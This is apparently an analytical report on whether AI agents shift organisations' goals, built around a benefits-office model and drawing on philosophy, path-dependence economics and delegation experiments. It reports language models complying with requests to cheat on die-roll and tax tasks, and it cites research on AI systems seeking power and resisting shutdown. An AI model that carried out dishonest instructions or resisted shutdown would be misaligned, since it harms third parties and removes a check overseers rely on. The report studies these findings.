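These accounts mostly explain how people come to value what their tools can do. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) better explains why they might stop valuing what the tools can't do. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. They are a problem for anyone who judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants, since the fox would not object to a policy that denied it grapes. For the same reason, a survey showing that managers are happy with their agent would be weak evidence that the office had lost nothing.

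The managers' loss of interest in outreach only partly resembles sour grapes. The fox thinks the grapes are out of reach, whereas a visit to the food bank takes an afternoon with or without the agent. Outreach has become slow only in comparison with the work the agent does. It may go out of reach later, when most of the outreach workers have left and nobody at the clinics remembers their names. If the managers decide only then that outreach never did much good, their change in preferences is a result of the cuts, not a cause. Researchers could check this by comparing the dates of the cuts with what managers said about outreach before and after.

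### When is a change of ends a loss?

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the philosopher John Dewey argues that people find their aims in the course of acting rather than beforehand. They threw things before they had targets, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make throwing more interesting. For Dewey, a wish becomes an aim only when somebody works out the means. Flying like a bird was a daydream until people studied how a bird, although heavier than air, stays up. Every advance in science, he adds, makes new aims possible.

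On this view, some of what Winner calls reverse adaptation is just intelligent behaviour, and nobody should want to stop it. Suppose the agent's records show six streets where hardly anyone claims. The office adjusts its ends to its means if it now aims to double the number of claims from those streets by next summer, a goal it could not sensibly have set before.

But Dewey didn't think that every such change was intelligent. He warned that people who don't examine their circumstances fall back on habit. He also warned that they fix on one consequence they like and lose sight of the rest, just as a finger held close to the eye can hide a mountain. A manager who checks the closed claims every morning and never asks who didn't apply makes this mistake.

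We therefore need a way to tell a harmful change of ends from a sensible one. A natural proposal is that a change is a loss to the deployer if the people responsible would not endorse it once they saw it. This handles the easy cases. If the office debates its priorities, decides that faster decisions matter more than it had thought, and publishes the new weights, it has lost nothing by its own standards. The change is a loss if nobody noticed it happening and the director, after looking at two years of budgets, says that this is not what the office is for.

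The hard case is a director who looks at the same budgets and says outreach never worked anyway. The process that changed the office's goals may also have produced the director's approval. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of this problem. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If we only ask which desires she endorses on reflection, we favor the obedience she was taught.

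Colburn answers that endorsement must also be independent, and that covert influence destroys independence. An influence is covert if it can explain what someone thinks only while it stays hidden from them. The fox can't believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that it believes this only because they are out of reach. Similarly, a cinema might flash single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. An audience member who finds out about the adverts may have other reasons to want ice cream, or may reject the desire, but the adverts can no longer be the whole explanation.

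This suggests a better criterion. A change of ends is a loss to the deployer unless the people responsible would endorse it for reasons that would still hold once they learned how it came about. Someone should tell the director that opinions of outreach fell as the agent was introduced and the team shrank, and then ask for reasons. A study showing that visits had produced few successful claims would be a good reason, but a lack of figures on outreach would not, because it results from what the agent can record.

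The test has to cover both covert influence and endorsement. Changes in an organisation's goals often go unnoticed without being covert in Colburn's sense, because anyone could have read the budget, so a test for covert influence alone would miss them. A test for endorsement alone would miss the director with sour grapes.

Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning*, proposes a different test, which is whether a person's preferences are coherent. Bovens argues that they are coherent after character planning (deliberately shaping one's wants to suit one's circumstances) but not after sour grapes. Incoherence would be a useful warning sign in an office that praised outreach in every speech but rewarded only closed claims. But an office that had also rewritten its speeches to match would look coherent, even though its goals might have changed more than the first office's.

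One problem with the proposed criterion is that its result depends on when managers are asked. Before adopting the agent, they are free of its influence but don't know what they will learn from using it. Afterwards they know more but may have changed too much to judge. It would help to ask at both times, and to show the reasons to managers at an office that never had an agent.

The result also depends on whom one asks. Dewey, in *Aims in Education*, contrasts aims that grow out of people's own activity with aims that others impose, and thinks imposed aims are unavoidable where social relations are unequal. A director may sincerely endorse a change that every outreach worker opposes. The families who have never claimed are not part of the deployer, so a change can pass the test and still be bad for them. The test can show whether the office has lost something it cared about, but not whether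 the office should have cared about it.

### Who decides what a tool is for

Dewey's objection concerns ends, but one can also object to Winner's view of means. Ends can adjust to "the character of the available means" only if the means have a settled character. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, reprinted in the anthology *Technology and Society*, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argue that artefacts don't start out with one, and that different social groups give the same artefact different meanings. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the nineteenth century thrilling, while many other people found it dangerous. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem, but they adopted it when it turned out to be faster.

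The tyre is a good counterexample to Winner. The racers wanted to win before and after they adopted it, but the tyre's purpose changed. Similarly, the northern office might treat the agent as a machine for closing claims, while the southern office treats it as a map of where people aren't claiming. If so, the offices' intentions would explain more than the agent does.

This has limits, however. The racers could decide that speed was what mattered, but they could not make a slow tyre fast by agreeing that it was. Similarly, interpretation alone cannot give the southern office a tool for contacting people who have no file.

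Pinch and Bijker also hold that arguments about an artefact eventually end and its design settles. An office that buys a finished agent may do so after that point. The users who helped decide what the agent was for were the vendor's earlier customers, who perhaps had no outreach teams and saw no harm in requiring a case number for every task. For the new buyer, the agent's character is fairly fixed, as Winner assumed. A deployer that builds its own agent, or can change one substantially, has more say. If the constructivists are right about the importance of users, reverse adaptation should be weaker among these deployers than among those that use an agent without changing it.

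## When cheaper actions change goals, and when the change lasts

The third premise is that when tools make some work easier, deployers change their goals as well as sensibly reallocating effort, and that the change lasts. A small model can show how much an office's activities change when work merely gets easier, and what else has to happen before its goals change too. The model is an illustration made for this report and uses no real data.

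### Cheaper claims, same goals

The benefits office has 100 staff hours a week to divide between claims and outreach. How it divides them depends on three numbers:

- w is the weight the office gives to claims, between 0 and 1. Outreach gets the rest.
- a is how many times more productive the agent makes an hour spent on claims. Without the agent, a is 1. With it, a is 4 here, which is more modest than the fifteenfold gain in the earlier example.
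- s is the elasticity of substitution, which economists use to measure how readily someone accepts more of one thing in place of another.

If the director thinks a closed claim and a newly reached family are roughly interchangeable, s is high. If the office wants a balance, so that closing more claims can't make up for a lack of outreach, s is low.

Suppose one unit of claims or outreach is what an hour of work produced before the agent arrived. A standard way to write the value of the office's work is then:

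value = [w × claims^((s−1)/s) + (1−w) × outreach^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The office does best when the last hour on claims adds as much value as the last hour on outreach:

w × a^((s−1)/s) × (claims hours)^(−1/s) = (1−w) × (outreach hours)^(−1/s)

Raising both sides to the power s and rearranging gives the ratio of hours:

claims hours / outreach hours = (w/(1−w))^s × a^(s−1)

The value formula needs a different form when s is exactly 1, but the ratio still holds. If the office gives its two aims equal weight, so that w is 0.5, the results are:

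| | Hours on claims | Claims work done | Outreach done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, any s | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent, s = 0.5 | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| Agent, s = 1 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Agent, s = 2 | 80 | 320 | 20 |

When s is 2, the agent leads staff to spend less time on outreach, as a critic of such tools might expect. When s is 0.5, the office does more than twice as much claims work in two-thirds of the time it used to spend, and staff use the hours saved for outreach, which the agent can't do at all.

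This is because a productive tool has two opposing effects. An hour spent on claims now achieves more, which is a reason to spend more hours on them. But the office also gets through more claims, so each additional claim is worth less to it. The two effects cancel out when s is 1.

The weight stays at 0.5 in all these cases, so nobody at the office has changed their mind. If the agent broke down, the office would go back to spending 50 hours on each task. Even the fall in outreach from 50 to 20 is therefore only reallocation.

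It's hard to say which value of s is realistic. Only so many people apply, so a real office would eventually run out of claims, which would push hours toward outreach whatever the value of s. But the model keeps the total at 100 hours, while a finance ministry might notice the savings and cut the office's budget.

The model also shows why you can't tell from timesheets whether an office's goals have changed. Suppose two offices each started with a weight of 0.5 on claims and now spend 80 hours a week on them. One has s = 2 and still weights its aims equally. The other has s = 1 and now gives claims a weight of 0.8. If both offices lost the agent, the first would go back to 50 hours on claims and the second would stay at 80.

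### When goals follow effort

Now suppose that the office's weights follow its habits. Each year, w moves a quarter of the way toward the share of hours that claims took up:

next year's w = w + ¼ × (claims' share of hours − w)

This could happen because next year's budget copies this year's staffing, or because managers who see nearly everyone working on claims start to think of claims as the job. The officials Merton described became attached to their rules in a similar way.

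The weight stays constant only if it equals the share of hours. When s is 1, the two are always equal, so the weight doesn't drift. For any other s, except in offices that already do only one kind of work, they are equal only when the odds w/(1−w) are 1/a. This gives a weight of 0.5 without the agent and 0.2 with it.

If s is above 1, this weight is a tipping point. When an office starts above it, the share of its hours it spends on claims is larger than its weight on claims, so that weight rises and the office ends up pursuing only claims. An office that starts below the tipping point ends up pursuing only outreach. The agent lowers the tipping point from 0.5 to 0.2, so every office that starts between those values ends up pursuing only claims instead of only outreach.

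The southern office, which gives outreach 60% of the weight, is one of them, because its w is 0.4. With s at 2 and no agent, it would gradually become an outreach office. With the agent, it spends 64% of its hours on claims in the first year, and its weight on claims rises to 0.46 after that year, 0.53 after the second and 0.75 after the fifth. The northern office starts at 0.8 and would move toward claims even without the agent. A third office that cared even more about outreach, with a w of 0.15, would still become an outreach office even with the same agent. So in this version of the model, the strong reading, that tools determine goals whatever anyone intends, is false.

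Whether the change lasts depends on when the office stops using the agent. If the southern office stopped after one year, its weight would be 0.46, below the old tipping point of 0.5, and it would drift back toward outreach. If it stopped at the end of the second year, its weight would be 0.53, and it would keep moving toward claims alone even without the agent. A trial that withdrew the agent after one year could therefore miss an effect that another year of use would have made permanent.

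When s is below 1, every office instead converges on a weight of 0.2, wherever it started. Without the agent, they would all converge on 0.5. In this case the deployers' intentions stop mattering, as in the strong reading, but using the agent makes every office care more about the work the agent cannot do.

The model's result depends almost entirely on the assumption that an office comes to value whatever its staff spend their hours on. Lower costs alone never changed a weight. This assumption restates the second premise, that people adjust their ends to their means, as arithmetic, so the model can't be evidence for that premise.

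The drift also depends on which record managers use. They might look less at timesheets than at the agent's log, which records results. Suppose w moves toward claims' share of the work done, with each claim counted as the hour it used to take. For s = 0.5, every office then converges on a weight of 0.8 rather than 0.2. The weight drifts toward claims even though the agent, the staff and s are the same.

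The model's results are also too extreme. When s is above 1, nearly every office eventually drops one of its two aims, even without an agent. Few real organisations narrow their aims this much, because laws, published aims and stubborn directors restrain them. Suppose an annual review pulled the southern office's weight back toward 0.4 as strongly as the staff's hours pulled it away. With s at 2, the weight would settle at about 0.67 with the agent and 0.25 without it. The office would keep both aims, but the agent would still make a large difference to the balance between them.

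### Why a small lead can last

Economists call a process path-dependent when a temporary push has permanent results. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) uses the term for a sequence of economic changes in which long-past events, including accidents, can strongly influence the outcome.

His example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to stop the typebars from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873 and finished the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs had no typebars to jam, and some had a more sensible keyboard that put the ten letters that make up most English words in one row.

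Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars also began to offer QWERTY, although the layout no longer had a mechanical purpose.

David explains this outcome by three conditions, and a benefits office could meet all of them. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system have to fit each other. Typists' skills had to match their keyboards, and the office's payment and audit systems may have to match its agent's case numbers. The second is economies of scale. If fifty other offices use the same agent, the office can hire staff who already know it. The third is that some investments are nearly irreversible. An office that has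 dismissed its outreach workers can't quickly get back the trust that clinics and community groups had in them.

David also noticed that manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Similarly, rewriting an AI agent's instructions may take an afternoon, while rebuilding a team and its contacts may take years. If so, an agent's lasting effects will mostly be on an organisation's staff and routines, and replacing the software won't undo them.

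The economist W. Brian Arthur built a general model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model covers technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a condition known as increasing returns. Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* sets out a simple version with two techniques, A and B, and two types of adopter. At first, one type gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other type gets the reverse. Each payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted that technique.

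If technology A happens to attract more early adopters than B, its lead can outweigh a newcomer's preference for B. Once 80 people have chosen A and fewer than 60 have chosen B, A is the better choice even for people who prefer B. The simulation guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that after some such point, every newcomer chooses the same technology regardless of preference.

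This resembles the tipping point in the benefits office, but in Arthur's model nobody's preferences change. Someone who likes B and adopts A would still choose B if the two were equally popular. Behaviour can become uniform and very hard to reverse while people still want what they wanted before. A lasting change in behaviour is therefore not enough to establish the third premise, which also requires people to value outreach less.

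### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence often causes avoidable harm. According to Puffert, they were criticizing a second version of Arthur's model, in which everybody has the same tastes. Technique A has a payoff of 10 at first, which rises by 1 for every ten adopters. Technique B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. If everyone chose B, its payoff would overtake A's after thirty adoptions and reach 31 after ninety, compared with 19 for A after the same number. But B's payoff stays at 4 until someone adopts it, so each newcomer chooses A.

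Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people can look ahead and coordinate. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money once B had become valuable. If nobody finds it worthwhile to fix a bad outcome, perhaps the fix would cost more than it would gain, in which case the outcome is the best available. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, history affects the outcome but makes it no less efficient.
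- In the second, the outcome is worse than some alternative, but nobody could have foreseen this, or changing course would cost too much.
- In the third, people could have had a better outcome at a worthwhile cost and failed to get it.

Only the third kind is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had demonstrated a real example. They also disputed David's evidence on keyboards. He had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout was so much faster that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis found these experiments dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most.

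Puffert accepts some of this, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis, who argued that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, gave no evidence that any maker did so when it mattered. David had shown that independent schools taught touch typing on QWERTY. Puffert also argues that most interesting cases involve people who could not foresee which option would turn out better. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, considers the classification into degrees "at best to be of limited usefulness" in historical work.

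Neither side has shown how common harmful lock-in is. David wrote in 1985 that his story was only illustrative and could not establish how much of the world works this way. The Dvorak keyboard's modest advantage in the later studies weakens his best-known case, but it isn't evidence that harmful lock-in is rare.

The objection has some merit for the benefits office. In the model, the southern office drifts only because nobody looks ahead. A director who saw the first year's figures could protect the outreach budget, probably at little cost, and end the problem. This is a good reason to expect less drift in well-run organisations than in the model.

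But the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis describe works only if someone still wants the better outcome and can gain by bringing it about. Families who have never claimed can't pay a software company to win the office back. And once the managers themselves weigh their goals differently, they no longer see a loss to correct. The objection is therefore stronger against the lock-in Arthur described, where tastes stay fixed, than against a drift in goals.

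### Organisations and expensive systems

David and Arthur wrote about markets, in which many separate people choose. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, apply the idea to single organisations. In their theory, self-reinforcing mechanisms carry an organisation through three stages that are likely to end in lock-in, although the organisation can still break out. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (2020), by the same three authors, revisits the theory and the criticism it had attracted.

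A benefits office could easily have such a mechanism. Staff who work with the agent get better at closing claims, so each new hour spent on claims achieves more. The smaller outreach team makes fewer visits and loses touch with the clinics, so each remaining visit achieves less. The gap in productivity then grows even if the agent never improves. In the model, a rises over time and the tipping point keeps falling. If the gap reached the fifteenfold figure of the earlier example, the tipping point would be about 0.06, so almost any office with s above 1 would end up pursuing claims alone.

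Chin and colleagues describe another way an AI system could have lasting effects on goals, which they call the "calcification of initial goals". An organisation buys an expensive AI system that works well toward certain goals but can't easily be turned to others. If the organisation later wants to change course, the cost of replacing the system discourages it. In extreme cases change may be practically impossible, for example if the system operates autonomously somewhere far away or runs on a blockchain that nobody can stop.

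In the model, goals change when perhaps they should not have. This argument is about goals that fail to change when they should, but the result can be similar. Suppose the office bought its agent during a backlog, when putting claims first was the right decision. The backlog clears, and the director wants to spend the next few years on outreach. If the case numbers, contracts and staff are all still organized around putting claims first, the office may announce outreach as its new official goal but keep rewarding work on claims, which remains its operative goal.

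Chin and colleagues offer this as an argument and give no example of an organisation it happened to. The size of the original bill also supports the argument less than it may seem to, because money already spent is no reason to keep a system, though people often treat it as one. The decision should depend on the cost of switching. Puffert calls lock-in from durable equipment the "most trivial" form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. A language-model agent that the office rents by the month, and can redirect with new written instructions, should lock it in much less than a custom-built system would. The interrelated parts around the agent are a better reason to expect goals to last, since the office rarely replaces them all at once.

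The same paper also discusses how goals change. Some change because an entity can now do more, and these changes, like the new aims Dewey described, need not be a loss. Chin and colleagues are more worried about organisations that take their goals directly from AI-generated plans. Such plans tend to favour what is easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue growth, and an organisation's stated objectives may move away from its values without any single decision being clearly wrong. No single step in the southern office's drift is clearly wrong either, since its weight on claims never rises by more than 0.08 in a year.

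### Rewarding what is easy to measure

An AI agent that keeps a log makes some work easier to measure, and managers may start to pay for what they can measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when this is a mistake. In economics, an "agent" is a person who works on behalf of a "principal". Here, the agent is a caseworker and the principal is the office.

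The caseworker decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The office sees only signals of that effort, which contain random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on the signals. The best contract maximises the benefit of the work minus the costs of the effort and of making the caseworker bear risk. With one signal, the cost of risk is half the caseworker's risk aversion, times the square of the bonus rate, times the variance of the error.

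If closing claims were the caseworker's only task, the office could pay a large bonus for each one closed, because the software agent's log counts claims almost without error and so nearly eliminates the cost of risk.

The answer changes when the employee has a second task. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on employees for whom the burden of work depends only on total effort, not on how it is split between tasks. On a fixed wage, a caseworker like this has no financial reason to prefer claims to outreach and may as well divide the day as the office asks. If the office pays a bonus for claims and nothing for outreach, the caseworker gives up bonus money for every hour spent on outreach. In the simplest case, even a small bonus would lead someone who cared only about pay and effort to stop doing outreach.

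Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when an employer has good, objective measures of some of the work. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should reward the other tasks that compete with it for attention. Their example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught trying to improve her own rating by giving students the answers to a state test.

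An office that wants to reward fast claims work without losing outreach can also change people's jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another, even if the two employees have identical abilities. One team could earn bonuses for claims while another did outreach for a fixed wage. This protects the outreach workers' attention, but someone at the top still has to defend their budget.

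The result supports a narrower claim than the third premise. The employer in this theory has fixed goals and would never knowingly choose a contract that sacrificed too much outreach. If measurable work crowds out the rest, the employer has misjudged how staff would respond and could reverse the damage by dropping the bonus. The theory also leaves out caseworkers who would visit the food bank because they think it matters. But a bonus could start the drift in the model. It moves hours toward claims, and if managers come to value whatever their staff spend time on, a mistake about pay could change the managers' goals.

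### The same behaviour from different goals

Deployers who want different things may behave alike even without drift, because many goals are easier to achieve with more options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for decision-makers who always choose the best action available. They asked whether advanced AI systems would tend to resist shutdown, but the mathematics applies just as well to an organisation choosing software.

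The analysis uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a discount rate for future rewards. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The question is which actions are best under most reward functions.

Suppose a deployer must make an irreversible choice between two systems. The first is a narrow agent that leads to only one end state, an office that closes claims quickly. The second is a general agent that can lead to any of three: an office that maps the streets where few people claim, one that fills its calendar with talks at clinics, or one that checks old decisions for mistakes. Each end state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution. A patient deployer, who cares only about the long run, will choose the system that can reach the end state with the highest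 reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the general agent is the right choice three times in four.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of swapping its rewards among the states, so they don't need to assume that goals are random. In the example, four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward on the general agent's side. Their theorem also covers much more complicated cases. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and certain further conditions hold, then the larger set is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as the smaller one.

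Deployers with different goals can all buy the same general agent, each for a different purpose, without any of their goals changing. An observer who saw only the purchases might wrongly conclude that the product had made them all want the same thing. Common behaviour across goals is good evidence that an option is useful for many purposes, but it is no evidence for the third premise.

Even as an account of behaviour, the theorem covers only optimal choices in processes with a finite number of states, and real organisations don't choose optimally. "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the rewards, but nobody picks an organisation's goals by shuffling rewards. A benefits office, for example, has a legal duty to decide claims, so it would start out favouring the end state that the narrow agent offers.

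More options are not always better, either. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well a decision-maker could do from it, averaged across many goals. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with one possible outcome scores 1/2, a choice of two scores 2/3 and a choice of three scores 3/4. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state that scores 3/4 and the other to a state that scores 2/3, yet the first action is best only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour. An office that urgently needs to clear its backlog might likewise do better with the narrow agent if the general one took an extra year to set up.

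## What experiments show about delegation and deference to machines

The fourth premise, that tools shift goals even among deployers whose intentions differ, is easiest to test in a laboratory, where researchers can assign the tools. The experiments that come closest to testing it are about cheating. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in four main studies on what people ask a machine to do for them when they can gain from dishonesty.

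### Ten rolls of a die

In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everybody saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Researchers have used versions of this task in hundreds of studies, and people's behaviour in it predicts real-world dishonesty such as fare-dodging.

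In study 1, the researchers assigned 597 people at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to hand the reporting to a simple machine agent, and they differed in how they instructed it:

- With explicit rules, participants stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another they were all sixes, and in the third they were sometimes too high.
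- With a high-level goal, they set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Study 2, with 801 people, was the same except that participants in the three machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. In study 3, another 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
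| Themselves | about 95% |
| Machine, explicit rules | about 75% |
| Machine, written instructions | about 75%, by participants' own classification |
| Machine, choice of training data | about 50% |
| Machine, high-level goal | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish to earn money without seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't avoid knowing that they asked for a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Written instructions can also be vague. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

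The researchers had not expected honesty with explicit rules to fall so far below that of people acting alone. The result suggests that delegating a task can encourage cheating even when people have to spell out the lie.

Part of the drop with the dial may come from how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who picked at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, which is close to the actual rate. The researchers got the same main results when they changed the dial's labels and when they used the size of the reported rolls as the measure, but careless choices could have affected those results too. This matters little for the first premise, because an interface that leads careless people to cheat still makes cheating more likely, but it makes the dial weaker evidence about what people wanted.

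### What random assignment rules out

Participants in study 1 didn't choose their interface, so people picking tools to suit their existing goals can't explain the results. Each group had about 150 people and should have started with much the same mix of honesty and greed, so the large differences between groups must come from the interfaces.

The effect also extended to people who were not already inclined to cheat. If about 95% of people are honest when they report for themselves and only about 15% are honest with the dial, then at least 80% must be honest in the first case but not the second. This is the best experimental support for the fourth premise, since a group that large must include people with quite different attitudes to money and lying.

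In study 2, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever interface they had, and their honesty rates were close to those in study 1. Köbis and colleagues had predicted more delegation when the interface was vague, as would happen if cheats were looking for cover. But in a supplementary study, participants could choose among agents after seeing how each had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Organisations that compare products before buying are in a similar position, so selection may explain a good deal in the market even though it explains nothing in study 1.

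### What the cheating experiments leave open

Participants wanted money before they saw the dial. In the previous section's model, the dial made cheating easier, and someone who valued money and honesty exactly as before might well cheat more as a result. The experiments therefore support the first premise across a wide range of people, but the change in behaviour could be pure reallocation. To test the third premise, the researchers would have needed to take the dial away and see whether people who had used it were now less honest on their own.

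In studies 3 and 4, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future, which counts against a lasting attachment to the tool. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

Participants could also gain only 25 cents at most by lying. Larger sums would increase both the temptation to lie and the guilt, and it's unclear which would increase more.

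The participants also acted alone, without the colleagues, auditors and legal duties that might stop the director of a benefits office from giving an agent a bad goal. But an office divides responsibility, which could make the director even more comfortable giving a vague goal. A director who would never tell caseworkers to reject valid claims might tell an agent to "keep costs down" and regard the rejections as the vendor's problem.

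Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the effect stated in its title, using a game in which group members pay into a common fund and all risk losing the rest of their money if the fund falls short of a target. It also describes earlier work by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose human delegates to decide on donations for them. People tended to choose the delegates who would give the least, and donations fell. So the direction of the effect depends on the task and on what the delegate can do, and delegating to a human can have the same bad effect as delegating to a machine.

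### Agents that refuse

Human staff may refuse to carry out a manager's bad instruction. Köbis and colleagues tested whether machines provide the same check. In study 3, participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent. The researchers then recruited 975 people as the human agents and paid them to follow the instructions.

Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people, but the machines were more likely to comply. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time, while many of the human agents gave up money to report the true rolls.

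Study 4 repeated the comparison using a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and human agents to declare 85%. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25–40% of requests for full cheating. Machines complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

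The researchers also tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the six combinations. In the die-roll task, the other three models usually kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the message.

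These models are old, and their compliance rates are a poor guide to what current agents would do. The results about people in studies 1 and 2 are less dated, because the machines there were simple algorithms that only carried out the participant's choice. The comparison with human agents is still useful to a deployer. If caseworkers object when a target leads them to neglect people, the director hears about it. An agent that carries out the same target without objecting removes one way for the office to find out that its operative goals have changed.

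### Errors of omission and commission

People can also change their behaviour because they accept what a machine tells them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own checking and judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to.

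A supervisor at the benefits office makes an error of commission by approving a wrong rejection even though the correct payslip is on the screen, and an error of omission by overlooking an urgent case because the dashboard didn't list it.

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The aid was very reliable but sometimes wrong, and the students who flew without it did better. This result may not hold for pilots, and an aid that was never wrong would presumably have helped.

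In a follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to make both types of error. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is discouraging for the benefits office, where staff can learn to doubt the agent's answers but get no answer at all about a family with no file. The comparison is loose, because the participants' task included noticing events the automation missed, whereas nobody may have told the supervisor to look for missing families.

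### Doctors and diagnostic advice

Most of the recent trials are in medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many doctors accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones, so even the most experienced group got most mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

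*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o but were free to ignore them. Half of the doctors were given correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

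Doctors with correct advice scored an average of 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large. Doctors with flawed advice got their first-choice diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The flawed advice therefore lowered scores even though using ChatGPT was optional and all the doctors had learned to evaluate its output critically.

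This trial had no group without AI, so it measures the effect of bad advice compared with good advice and can't show whether doctors would have done better with none. The AI's advice was also wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases, much more often than a hospital would be likely to tolerate from a real product.

Results from ordinary clinics look different. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which took their history and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. If specialists had simply adopted these reports, their clinical notes should have differed from the notes on patients who had not used the chatbot, but a classifier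 could tell the two apart little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

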